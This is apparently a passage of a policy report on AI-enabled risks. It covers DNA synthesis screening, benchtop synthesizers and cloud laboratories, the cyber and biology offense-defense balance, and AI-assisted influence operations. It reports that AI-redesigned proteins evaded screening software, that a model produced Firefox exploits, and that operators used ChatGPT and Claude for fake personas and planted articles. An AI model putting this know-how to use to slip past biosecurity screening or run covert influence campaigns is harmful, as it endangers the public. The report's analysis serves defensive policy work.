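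China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants the United States and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI. It argues that a joint commitment would suit both countries because it would cost AI developers little and be relatively easy to verify. A joint commitment would also make it harder for customers to avoid national rules by ordering from abroad. The 34% figure counts companies rather than the amount of DNA they sell, so it doesn't show how much of the market an American rule would not cover.

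American purchasing power might achieve part of this without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to the US market. NSTM-6 gives them that incentive only for sales to federally funded customers, and S. 3741 would extend it to sales to all American customers. Neither would have much influence on a supplier that sells only in its own country.

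*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out four goals for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The first two are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, and an attacker chose one supplier at random, the chance of catching a dangerous order would be about 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Attackers might not choose at random, so the third goal is to keep them from finding out which suppliers are weak. The fourth is to keep DNA cheap and easy to buy for honest customers, since excessive delays would slow research and reduce support for screening.

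### Does the case for screening depend on slow progress in AI?

Screening would still be useful if AI's biology skills grew quickly, and might become more useful. In the earlier example, a four-step attack succeeds about once in 5,000 tries. If screening halves the attacker's chance of obtaining materials, the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, so screening prevents about one successful attack per 10,000 attempts.

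With AI's help at the design step, the same attack succeeds once in 1,250 tries. Screening cuts that to once in 2,500, preventing one successful attack per 2,500 tries. This is four times the benefit without AI's help, because more attackers get far enough for screening to matter.

This assumes that screening works as well as before, but AI design tools could make it less effective. Even so, screening in this example would prevent as many attacks as it did without AI if it stopped only one in eight of the attackers who could otherwise obtain the materials, instead of one in two. AI that helped attackers avoid ordering DNA altogether would be a more serious problem, because better screening software wouldn't stop them.

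In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than those without it at completing the core tasks, which makes it easier to accept a policy that takes full force in October 2027. If newer models help novices much more, screening will be one of the few remaining obstacles, and a rule that leaves out private buyers will look far too narrow. Screening companies may be able to update their software in months, but extending the rules to every supplier will probably take years, so Congress should start on that extension without waiting for clear evidence that AI has made novices dangerous.

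## Will benchtop synthesizers and automated laboratories make screening obsolete?

Benchtop synthesizers and automated laboratories probably won't make screening obsolete in the next few years, but they could open gaps in it. The benchtop synthesizers on sale at the end of 2024 made only short pieces of DNA, and the American policy of November 2026 requires a screener's approval for each job on a new machine if the buyer is federally funded. No similar rule seems to apply to automated laboratories that run experiments for customers, although their operators are in a good position to notice misuse.

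### What a benchtop synthesizer does

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Some are about the size of a minifridge. The user gives the machine a file of the desired sequence, and it produces the DNA from a supply of chemicals, often within hours. The laboratory doesn't have to wait for a delivery or reveal its sequence to another company, which matters to a firm developing a valuable vaccine. But this also means that DNA suppliers don't see the sequence and can't check it.

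*Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report for NTI by Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023), lists benchtop synthesizers from the 1990s that use toxic chemicals and need skilled technicians. Newer machines use enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in living things. The enzymes work in water and produce no hazardous waste, and the machines are much easier to run. The French company DNA Script launched the first enzymatic model in 2021 and claims that a laboratory can set it up in 15 minutes.

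### What limits the machines

The main limit is length, because the machine adds one base (one letter of the sequence) at a time and each addition can fail. If each addition succeeds 99.5% of the time, the share of strands without an error is

$$0.995^{120} \approx 55\%, \qquad 0.995^{200} \approx 37\%, \qquad 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Laboratories make long DNA by joining short pieces and checking the result. Carter and colleagues found that making the longest DNA still required living cells and trained staff, and they doubted that anyone would fully automate those steps within ten years.

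A 2023 report put the limit for benchtop machines at about 200 bases. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives 120 for the best of the new machines. The two reports covered different machines, so the lower figure doesn't mean the technology got worse. DNA Script's machine improved from 80 bases in the 2023 report to 120 in the 2024 one. By comparison, a gene fragment or gene is often 500 to 5,000 base pairs long, and most viral genomes are longer than 10,000.

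Both reports also forecast when a machine would make much longer DNA automatically. Carter and colleagues relied on more than 30 interviews, and IFP worked with forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus.

| Forecast | About 5,000 base pairs | 10,000 base pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, May 2023 | Very likely between 2025 and 2028 | Possible between 2028 and 2033 |
| IFP, December 2024 | September 2028 (middle half of forecasts: August 2027 to May 2030) | July 2030 (July 2028 to January 2033) |

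The later forecast is a little more cautious, and progress in the meantime was slower than manufacturers had planned. Telesis Bio, an American company, already sold a machine that joined short pieces of DNA, and it intended to add DNA synthesis to the machine from 2023. At the end of 2024, IFP still listed this as a plan.

In November 2026, Telesis Bio (2026) announced that its newer platform produces DNA ready for experiments in less than a day, inside the customer's laboratory. This is the company's own claim, and the announcement gives neither a maximum length nor a price, so it doesn't show whether the 5,000-base forecast has come true. The company is selling the platform to teams that use AI to discover drugs. Those teams can now design candidates faster than they can get the DNA to test them, so better AI may increase demand for machines that bypass DNA suppliers.

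Price is another obstacle. IFP lists DNA Script's machine at $292,000, and its forecasters expected the cheapest 5,000-base machine to cost about $190,000 in 2030. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210. For $190,000, a laboratory could place roughly 900 to 2,700 such orders, and a machine would also need reagents (the chemicals and enzymes it uses up). Central suppliers can also adopt the new enzymes, and some already sell DNA with about one error in 70,000 bases.

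The forecasters therefore expected few sales. Their central estimate for 2030 was 54 machines worldwide that could make DNA 5,000 base pairs long, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 11 to 172. However, machines that make short DNA are spreading. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) reports that DNA Script signed up distributors in Latin America, Japan and South Korea in March.

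### The new rules for machines

In 2023, there were no formal guidelines for benchtop synthesizers, and Carter and colleagues urged governments to plan binding rules within two years. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the 2024 framework bound only federally funded research. NSTM-6, which came about 18 months after the two-year period ended, also binds only federally funded research.

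The new policy is much stricter about the machine itself. NTI explains that the 2024 framework covered the sale of machines, whereas a machine sold under the new policy must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Every sequence is therefore checked, even if the user has passed the customer check or is using a colleague's machine. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

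Offline use is contentious because some laboratories keep their equipment off the internet to protect secrets. An offline machine could check sequences against a stored list, but the list would go out of date and someone might extract it. The machine could also refuse a request but not report it, so nobody would learn that a user had tried ten times to make something dangerous, or notice a suspicious pattern across several machines.

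IFP's 2024 report describes a way to screen sequences for synthesizers that are kept offline. The user sends the sequence to a screening service from a separate computer. If the sequence is approved, the service issues a digital certificate for it, which the user carries into the laboratory on a small hardware key. The synthesizer makes only what the certificate allows. The screening service SecureDNA had put this into practice on benchtop machines by 2024, so offline laboratories don't need a general exemption from screening.

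IFP expected that the first generation of these safeguards would probably not stop a highly skilled attacker with unlimited access to a machine. But few people have both the skill and the access, and a refused job can alert the authorities to anyone else who tries.

The bigger weakness is that the policy applies only to new machines. According to 王方, Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warned that someone could still misuse the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to.

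### Can other controls cover the old machines?

Controlling reagent sales is probably the best way to extend safeguards to machines already in use, because owners have to keep buying reagents. In its advice on the 2024 framework, the Center for Health Security (2024) told manufacturers to sell proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers, and to apply this rule to customers who had bought their machines before the framework existed. IFP would also track each transfer of reagents, as American law requires for medicines. These controls work only on machines that depend on their manufacturer's own reagents, but they don't require anyone to find or alter the machines.

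Customer checks at the time of sale are necessary but go out of date when a laboratory closes or sells its equipment. The Center for Health Security therefore wanted manufacturers to track machines that change owners. Repeated checks need not cost much. IFP's 2026 report cites a study in which checking a customer with AI's help cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate.

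Buy-backs would permanently remove old machines, but they cost more. At $190,000 each, buying 54 machines would cost about $10 million and buying 172 about $33 million. Governments could afford to buy back the most capable machines if some reached the market without safeguards. Buying back the older ones would make less sense, because they make only short DNA and are much less useful to an attacker.

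Export controls don't help much at present. They cover machines designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 bases, so they exclude the 120-base machines, and they don't apply to sales within a country. They are also hard to enforce. Telesis Bio found in 2021 that distributors had sold some of its products into embargoed countries.

IFP argues that building screening into new benchtop machines now would be far easier than adding it to thousands of them later. Yet as of November 2026, Monrad and colleagues, whose organization funds this kind of work, knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

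### Cloud laboratories and AI-run experiments

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. Customers send instructions, robots carry them out, and the laboratory returns the data. Contract research organizations offer a similar service, though human staff often do the work. An AI system can also be the customer, so no person needs to read each set of results before the next experiment is ordered.

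In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment of this kind, which aimed to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. In a process called a closed loop, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the previous best. At one minute per test, a technician would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to prepare 36,000 tests.

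The result shows that automation can replace much manual work. A robot measures and mixes small amounts of liquid the same way every time, while several novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at similar work. GPT-5 also did part of the planning by choosing which recipes to try.

But the task suited AI unusually well. The team used a single, harmless protein that glows, so a machine could measure success quickly and cheaply, and Wei expects AI to improve fastest under that condition. Many biology projects involve many steps, and a mistake may not show up until days later. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedure. The agents in LabBench were weakest at choosing the next experiment. The closed loop is therefore good evidence that AI can optimize a process that already works, but weak evidence that it can get a difficult new one to work without experts.

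### The operator as a checkpoint

Automation could make misuse easier to detect, because someone other than the user runs the equipment. People outside a private laboratory may not know what a scientist there is doing. A cloud laboratory's operator has the customer's name, full instructions and results, and can stop a job partway through. The operator can also notice a series of jobs that look harmless separately but not together.

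How useful this is depends on what the operator knows about the materials. Instructions to move liquid from one tube to another look much the same whatever the liquid is. IFP similarly argues that ordinary equipment reveals much less about a buyer's purpose than a DNA sequence does. An operator would need customers to declare the sequences and organisms in their samples, and would have to test some samples to check the declarations.

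The operator of a cloud laboratory also has to check customers itself. If the laboratory orders DNA on a customer's behalf, the supplier may see only the laboratory's name. The supplier could then approve the order because it trusts the laboratory, even though it would have refused the customer.

AI-run experiments make these checks harder to do by hand. The Ginkgo project averaged about 6,000 tests per round, too many for a reviewer to study each one. Software would have to compare each batch with the customer's declared purpose and send a person only those that don't match. In the OpenAI project, software checked that the robots could physically carry out the designs, but that check doesn't show whether an experiment is dangerous.

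Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly operators check jobs today, because the checks are mostly a matter of company policy. American law requires anyone, including a cloud laboratory, who possesses certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government. NSTM-6 could affect where a laboratory gets its DNA. But no general American rule seems to require operators to verify their customers, screen jobs or report suspicious ones.

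Monrad and colleagues announced that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, is starting a program that will first cover contract research organizations, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. They also want better ways to pass warning signs to the police. A customer whom one laboratory turns away can try another unless somebody connects the two attempts.

Safeguards are easier to update at cloud laboratories than on benchtop machines, because a cloud laboratory keeps its equipment and can change its checks for every customer at once, as an AI company can with a classifier. A rule for operators could therefore take effect soon after a government adopted it, though writing the rule might take years.

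### How long might the chokepoint hold?

The evidence suggests that benchtop machines will not replace DNA suppliers soon. They cost far more than ordering DNA, the models on sale in 2024 made strands much shorter than a gene, and in June 2026 IFP described the number in use as small. The main reason for doubt is that the capability of the newest platforms is unknown.

NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027, about 11 months before the central forecast for a 5,000-base machine. But the forecast gives a 25% chance that such a machine will arrive before August 2027, before the policy is fully in force. The gap is wider for private buyers, because Congress has not yet extended the rules to them.

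Screening may weaken sooner because long DNA is becoming easier to build from short pieces. In November, Monrad and colleagues wrote that better assembly methods had made it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders. Five months earlier, two staff members at their organization, Sentinel Bio, had helped present DNA screening as the most promising place to intervene. Sentinel Bio now accepts that it may one day have to give screening lower priority. A funder has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own main project, so its warning is worth taking seriously.

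The answer is to screen shorter pieces as well, and the American threshold of 50 nucleotides already does this to some extent. SecureDNA can check pieces as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. But about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and IFP estimates that up to five times as many make short DNA. Regulators might therefore have to deal with around 1,000 companies, which would need a way to compare suspicious orders.

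Any timeline beyond this is conjecture. If the forecasts are roughly right, most gene-length DNA will probably still come from central suppliers around 2030, and screening their orders will remain worthwhile. Screening is much less certain to stop a skilled attacker for that long. In IFP's model, which assumes that attackers can't easily tell which suppliers screen, there is little benefit until more than half of suppliers do it. Poor coverage could therefore make screening fail before any new machine makes it obsolete.

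## Does faster AI progress favor defenders in cyber and attackers in biology?

Faster AI progress favors defenders in cyber only once they fix most of the flaws they find and install the fixes before attackers strike, which many don't yet do. In biology, it favors attackers only as long as the main defense is a vaccine that scientists start developing after an outbreak begins. Protective equipment and air-cleaning systems could change that, but only if governments buy them in advance.

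The usual argument for the claim starts with how much control defenders have over the target. A software company can search its own code for flaws before it ships a product and then send one fix to every customer. Nobody can update the human body that way, so when a new virus appears, defenders need a vaccine, a drug or better ventilation in buildings, which are slow to produce and roll out. The attacker has to release a contagious virus only once, because infected people then carry it to others.

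### How added investment can help attackers first and defenders later

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that it can change just because both sides invest more, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. Suppose a country builds a wall along half its border. An invader goes around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

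Their cyber model counts zero days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, and each side searches independently. The chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is 1 − *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold

$$E[S] = A \times \left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

zero days, as long as neither side runs out of flaws to find. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, they will probably have only one in common, which leaves the attacker with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and once each has found all 100, there are no zero days left. With equal effort, the balance turns when each side has found half the flaws.

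Better AI tools work like added investment because they let both sides find more flaws for the same effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated searching to help attackers at first and defenders eventually. They also expect defenders to gain if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Earlier research, though inconclusive, suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same ones. AI may be changing this, since two security firms using AI separately found the same PHP flaws.

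Four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- an attack on a fully defended point fails;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point;
- with less investment, the attacker can find a poorly defended point;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Defending a warship against missiles probably doesn't meet the second condition. Each interceptor can miss, and if the ship fired enough of them to cover every approach, they would hit one another. If so, adding missiles on both sides would keep favoring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so they take no position on whether faster progress favors attackers in biology.

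The cyber model also assumes that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone still has to write a fix and install it. The table shows an extended model in which defenders fix only some of the flaws they find before an attack.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 90% | If they fix half |
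|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw. Mozilla is above that threshold, having fixed all 271 flaws it counted in one Firefox release. Open-source maintainers probably fix half or fewer, even allowing for reports too recent for them to have dealt with.

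### Chismon's case that attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI currently helps attackers more because they face fewer constraints on how they use it. Martin reports that Chismon began his September argument by citing security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

Attackers can see at once whether an attempt worked, while defenders often can't. Defenders also have to make their changes on live systems, where a person must answer for any mistake. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same.

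Much defensive work is also slow for reasons that better AI doesn't remove. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives Chismon's example of a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's systems for intruders. Before the center can start work, the organization has to agree on legal questions and policies and move data out of live systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that critical sectors need reliable tools, but there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools. Attackers don't need such checks.

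Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that attackers can't give an AI agent broad access and walk away. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, he points out that an agent that scans the wrong target or reveals who is running it can get its operator arrested. An engineer whose automated change breaks the company network might face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually not arrest. His objection is fair for criminals within reach of the police, but it matters much less for attackers who work for a hostile government or live under its protection.

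Krell and Chismon recommend similar remedies. Krell wants organizations to approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance and test that they can undo them. Chismon would start with tasks in which AI only advises a person, such as summarizing reports of new threats. He also wants research into proving that an action is safe. For example, if AI could analyze a company's traffic logs and show every route customers use to connect, the company could close the other routes without fear of locking anyone out.

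Chismon's argument is therefore most convincing about the present. The constraints he describes come from organizations' rules and their fear of outages, and better testing and clearer responsibility could loosen both. But this would take time, and he warns organizations not to wait for AI to defend them.

### The case that defenders win in the long run

AI developers and some software makers expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity in the long run. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that they would help attackers find more flaws, and they did. Today, defenders routinely run fuzzers on important open-source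 software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, with defenders using them to fix flaws before new code ships.

The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because an expert still has to work out how to turn a crash found by a fuzzer into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can do that too. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits from flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment.

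Defenders had an advantage because models were weak at attacking, and that advantage disappeared with one new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its jump in attacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at writing patches. Developers probably can't count on improving either attacking or patching alone.

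Mozilla makes a stronger argument in *The zero-days are numbered*. It says attackers have had the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert effort finding one that automated tools had missed. If AI can find every flaw that an expert can, defenders can find those flaws cheaply too. Mozilla says it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It concludes that the flaws in its software are finite and that defenders can finally find them all, which would meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition.

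Firefox is a favorable case for defenders, since one organization maintains the code and can update users' browsers automatically. But Mozilla warns in a footnote that programmers who rely more on AI may produce code too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. New code also brings new flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model leaves out. They think defenders would have a decisive advantage only if they found large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

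### How long would the transition last?

Chismon is describing the present, while Carlini's team is predicting the eventual balance between attackers and defenders, so they disagree less than it seems. The team expects a "tumultuous" transition and says that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

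The outcome then depends on whether fixes spread faster than attacks. Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every week, while the share of systems without the fix halves every two weeks. After four weeks, there are 16 times as many attackers and a quarter as many exposed systems, so there are about four times as many attacks per week as at the start, and the number is still rising. If the exposed share instead halves twice a week, it falls to 1/256 of its starting level after four weeks, and attacks fall to a sixteenth of their original rate.

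Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they patch them. In this model, security can get worse even if AI speeds up both sides in the same proportion, because the defenders' bottleneck can move, for example from finding flaws to patching them. Defenders who don't speed up at all do worse still. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), new flaws and attacks come four times as fast while defenders keep their old pace, and the number of flaws open to attack grows substantially.

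These models use assumed numbers, so they can show which quantities matter but not how large those quantities are today. The practical advice in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) also follows from a model, but it fits the experience of open-source maintainers. Once people find flaws faster than they can fix them, finding more adds little. Organizations gain more by building the capacity to fix more flaws, starting with those attackers are most likely to use, and by reducing the connections through which a break-in can spread.

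The transition could last years. According to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, Britain plans to have its AI-based defense of critical infrastructure running within that time. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking skills of leading models. If the British schedule is typical, attackers would have several generations of freely available models to use before such defenses were complete.

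Some attacks may not follow the pattern. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's latest annual review began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Neither of these needs a flaw in the code. Unlike the flaws in a program, which may be finite, the ways to deceive an employee can't be fully listed. The best defenses against these attacks limit the damage, for example by requiring a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is useless on its own.

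### Why vaccines arrive late

The development of Covid-19 vaccines supports the pessimistic view of biology. Moderna settled on its vaccine design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the final trial began in July, and the results came in November. Even if AI had cut the design time to zero, the vaccine would have arrived only about two days earlier.

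Production and delivery then took about as long again. By early November 2021, 11 months after the first British authorization, about half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in 20 people in low-income countries had.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It would do this by preparing prototype vaccines for families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories on standby. That would be much faster than 11 months, but might still be too slow. Scientists reported the Omicron variant of the Covid virus in late November 2021. Blood surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggest that the share of Americans who had ever caught the virus rose from about a third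 that December to well over half by February. A new vaccine developed in 100 days would have been ready in early March.

An attacker can also choose a virus for which no vaccine exists, and AI design tools may eventually give attackers more such viruses to choose from. Defenders can't stockpile a vaccine for every possible virus, so vaccines alone don't meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition, that the defender can cover every point.

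But biological attackers don't have the quick feedback that helps hackers. They can't see within seconds whether a virus will spread between people, and they can hardly run a trial without being noticed. The 2025 laboratory study of novices found no clear benefit from AI. Faster AI progress will favor biological attackers only to the extent that it helps them in the laboratory, which is still uncertain.

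### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who doubted the American policy on DNA orders, proposed a broader program in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic on their own. In designing the program, he assumed that some of them would try and that a vaccine would come too late to prevent the worst.

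Delay means keeping dangerous agents from attackers for as long as possible. Besides synthesis screening, Esvelt wants a treaty against experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, and rules that make laboratories liable for catastrophes. The treaty would protect information rather than materials, since attackers could use a published list of pandemic viruses to choose which ones to make.

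Detection has to work for new viruses, so tests for known diseases aren't enough. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in samples from places such as sewers and airports and looking for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means the response starts with about one-eleventh as many infections. Without measures to slow the spread, however, infections would reach the higher number two weeks later.

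Defense is the most important part of the program because it can stop a virus without any knowledge of what the virus is. Esvelt wants reliable, comfortable respirators for all essential workers, so that food, power and hospitals keep running, as well as lamps that use far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be harmless to people. If one infected person would normally infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once defenders block more than a share

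$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

of transmission. For *R* = 3, that is about 67%. If masks block half of transmission and cleaner air blocks 40% of what remains, each infected person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. Defenders therefore don't need to protect everyone perfectly, which makes covering the whole population more realistic than it sounds. A virus as contagious as measles, with an *R* of 12 or more, would require them to block about 92%.

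This equipment is fairly cheap compared with a pandemic. If a reusable respirator cost $50, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $2.5 billion. The evidence for the lamps is thinner. It comes mostly from laboratory tests of how well they kill airborne germs, and good results there don't guarantee fewer infections in homes and offices. Respirators work only if people wear them properly. The bigger problem may be paying for preparations year after year when no pandemic comes. The United States handed out much of its stock of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

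### Can AI strengthen biological defense?

Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's ability to improve biological defense deserves at least as much attention as its threats. When he helped prepare the first federal guidance on DNA orders, officials wanted to know what each customer was buying and what they intended to do with it. They developed lists and software for the first question but did much less about the second, which requires understanding human behavior. If he were starting again, he would also bring in people who understand logistics and relations between customers and vendors.

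AI could plausibly help with both questions. It could compare a customer's orders with the work of similar laboratories and flag unusual combinations for a reviewer. The study in which AI made customer checks much cheaper without making them less accurate gives some support for this. AI could also help design prototype vaccines before an outbreak, or spot a sequence that is becoming more common among the millions in a sewage sample.

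These uses speed up the information work in defense, but people still have to collect samples, run trials and build factories. AI progress alone therefore won't let vaccines keep up with a fast outbreak. It helps more when governments have already paid for physical defenses. For example, a faster warning helps a country much more if its nurses already have respirators.

### Who should get capable models first?

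In cyber, the case for giving defenders the best models first depends on how many fixes reach users before attackers have similar tools. Early access therefore helps most at companies that can update millions of users automatically, and does little for maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. Checking new code before release is probably the best long-term use of these models, because it leaves fewer flaws to patch later.

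In biology, a head start of a few months would do little for vaccines, which take longer than that even in the best case. It would help more with screening software, which its makers can update centrally, as they did in 2025 after researchers got AI-redesigned proteins past it. AI developers could therefore give early access to screening companies, and to a few teams working on prototype vaccines and detection, long before any wider release.

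They should also be more careful about whom they include. If a hacker steals a cyber model, many of the flaws it finds may already have patches. But no update can undo the theft of a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, so protection has to be in people's homes and workplaces already.

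## Can monitoring and account takedowns contain AI-assisted influence operations?

Platforms and AI companies can probably contain most influence operations that depend on fake social media accounts by removing the accounts involved, partly because these operations rarely find an audience anyway. Such takedowns do much less against operators who place stories in real news outlets, run their own AI models or work through private conversations.

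### How an influence operation works

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Its operators make content, run accounts that look authentic and find an audience.

AI has made the first two steps take much less work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. They used ChatGPT to write social media content, get code for automating logins, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described a more automated case, in which a commercial operation had Claude decide when more than 100 invented people should comment on, like or share posts.

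Finding an audience is still hard. A new fake account has few real followers, so much of its early engagement comes from other fake accounts. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports on an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to write comments about the US-Iran war. The comments typically got single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the campaign's own accounts.

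In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large network of fake Twitter accounts, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite this result but caution that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout may not capture.

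CSIS points out that AI doesn't give influence operations a trusted audience. The most successful operations that OpenAI has exposed reached people through someone else's audience instead.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two such operations. In the first, Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report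 about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

In the second, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen small and medium outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such authentic-sounding language a few years ago. AI helped these operators reach an audience by getting their articles past editors.

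### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI grades each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. The six categories are, roughly:

1. The operation stays on one platform and in one community.
2. It reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or politicians amplify it.
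6. It leads to a change in policy, to violence or to a call for violence.

The table shows OpenAI's grades for operations it disclosed between June and October 2026. Most of the campaigns OpenAI tracks fall into the lowest two categories, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

| Disclosed | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
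| June | Chinese-linked campaign on tariffs | 1 |
| June | Chinese-linked campaign on data centers | 2 |
| August | Russian promotion of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community | Low end of 3 |
| October | Iranian social media comments | 2 |
| October | Iranian articles under invented names | 4 |
| October | Russian front think tank and hoaxes | 5 |

The scale grades how far a message travels, which is easier to observe than whether anyone believed it. The Iranian articles reached Category 4 because real outlets published them, though many drew few comments or reactions. The Russian operation reached Category 5 because politicians in several countries commented on its stories. The grades don't measure how many Peruvians or Poles changed their minds about Ukraine, and a Category 4 operation doesn't necessarily have twice the effect of a Category 2 one.

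Defenders' responses can also raise the grade. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's evidence for the Russian operation's impact included fact-checks and official denials. In May, the operators claimed credit for a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government probably had to deny this, but the denial may have spread the story further.

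### What AI companies and platforms can each see

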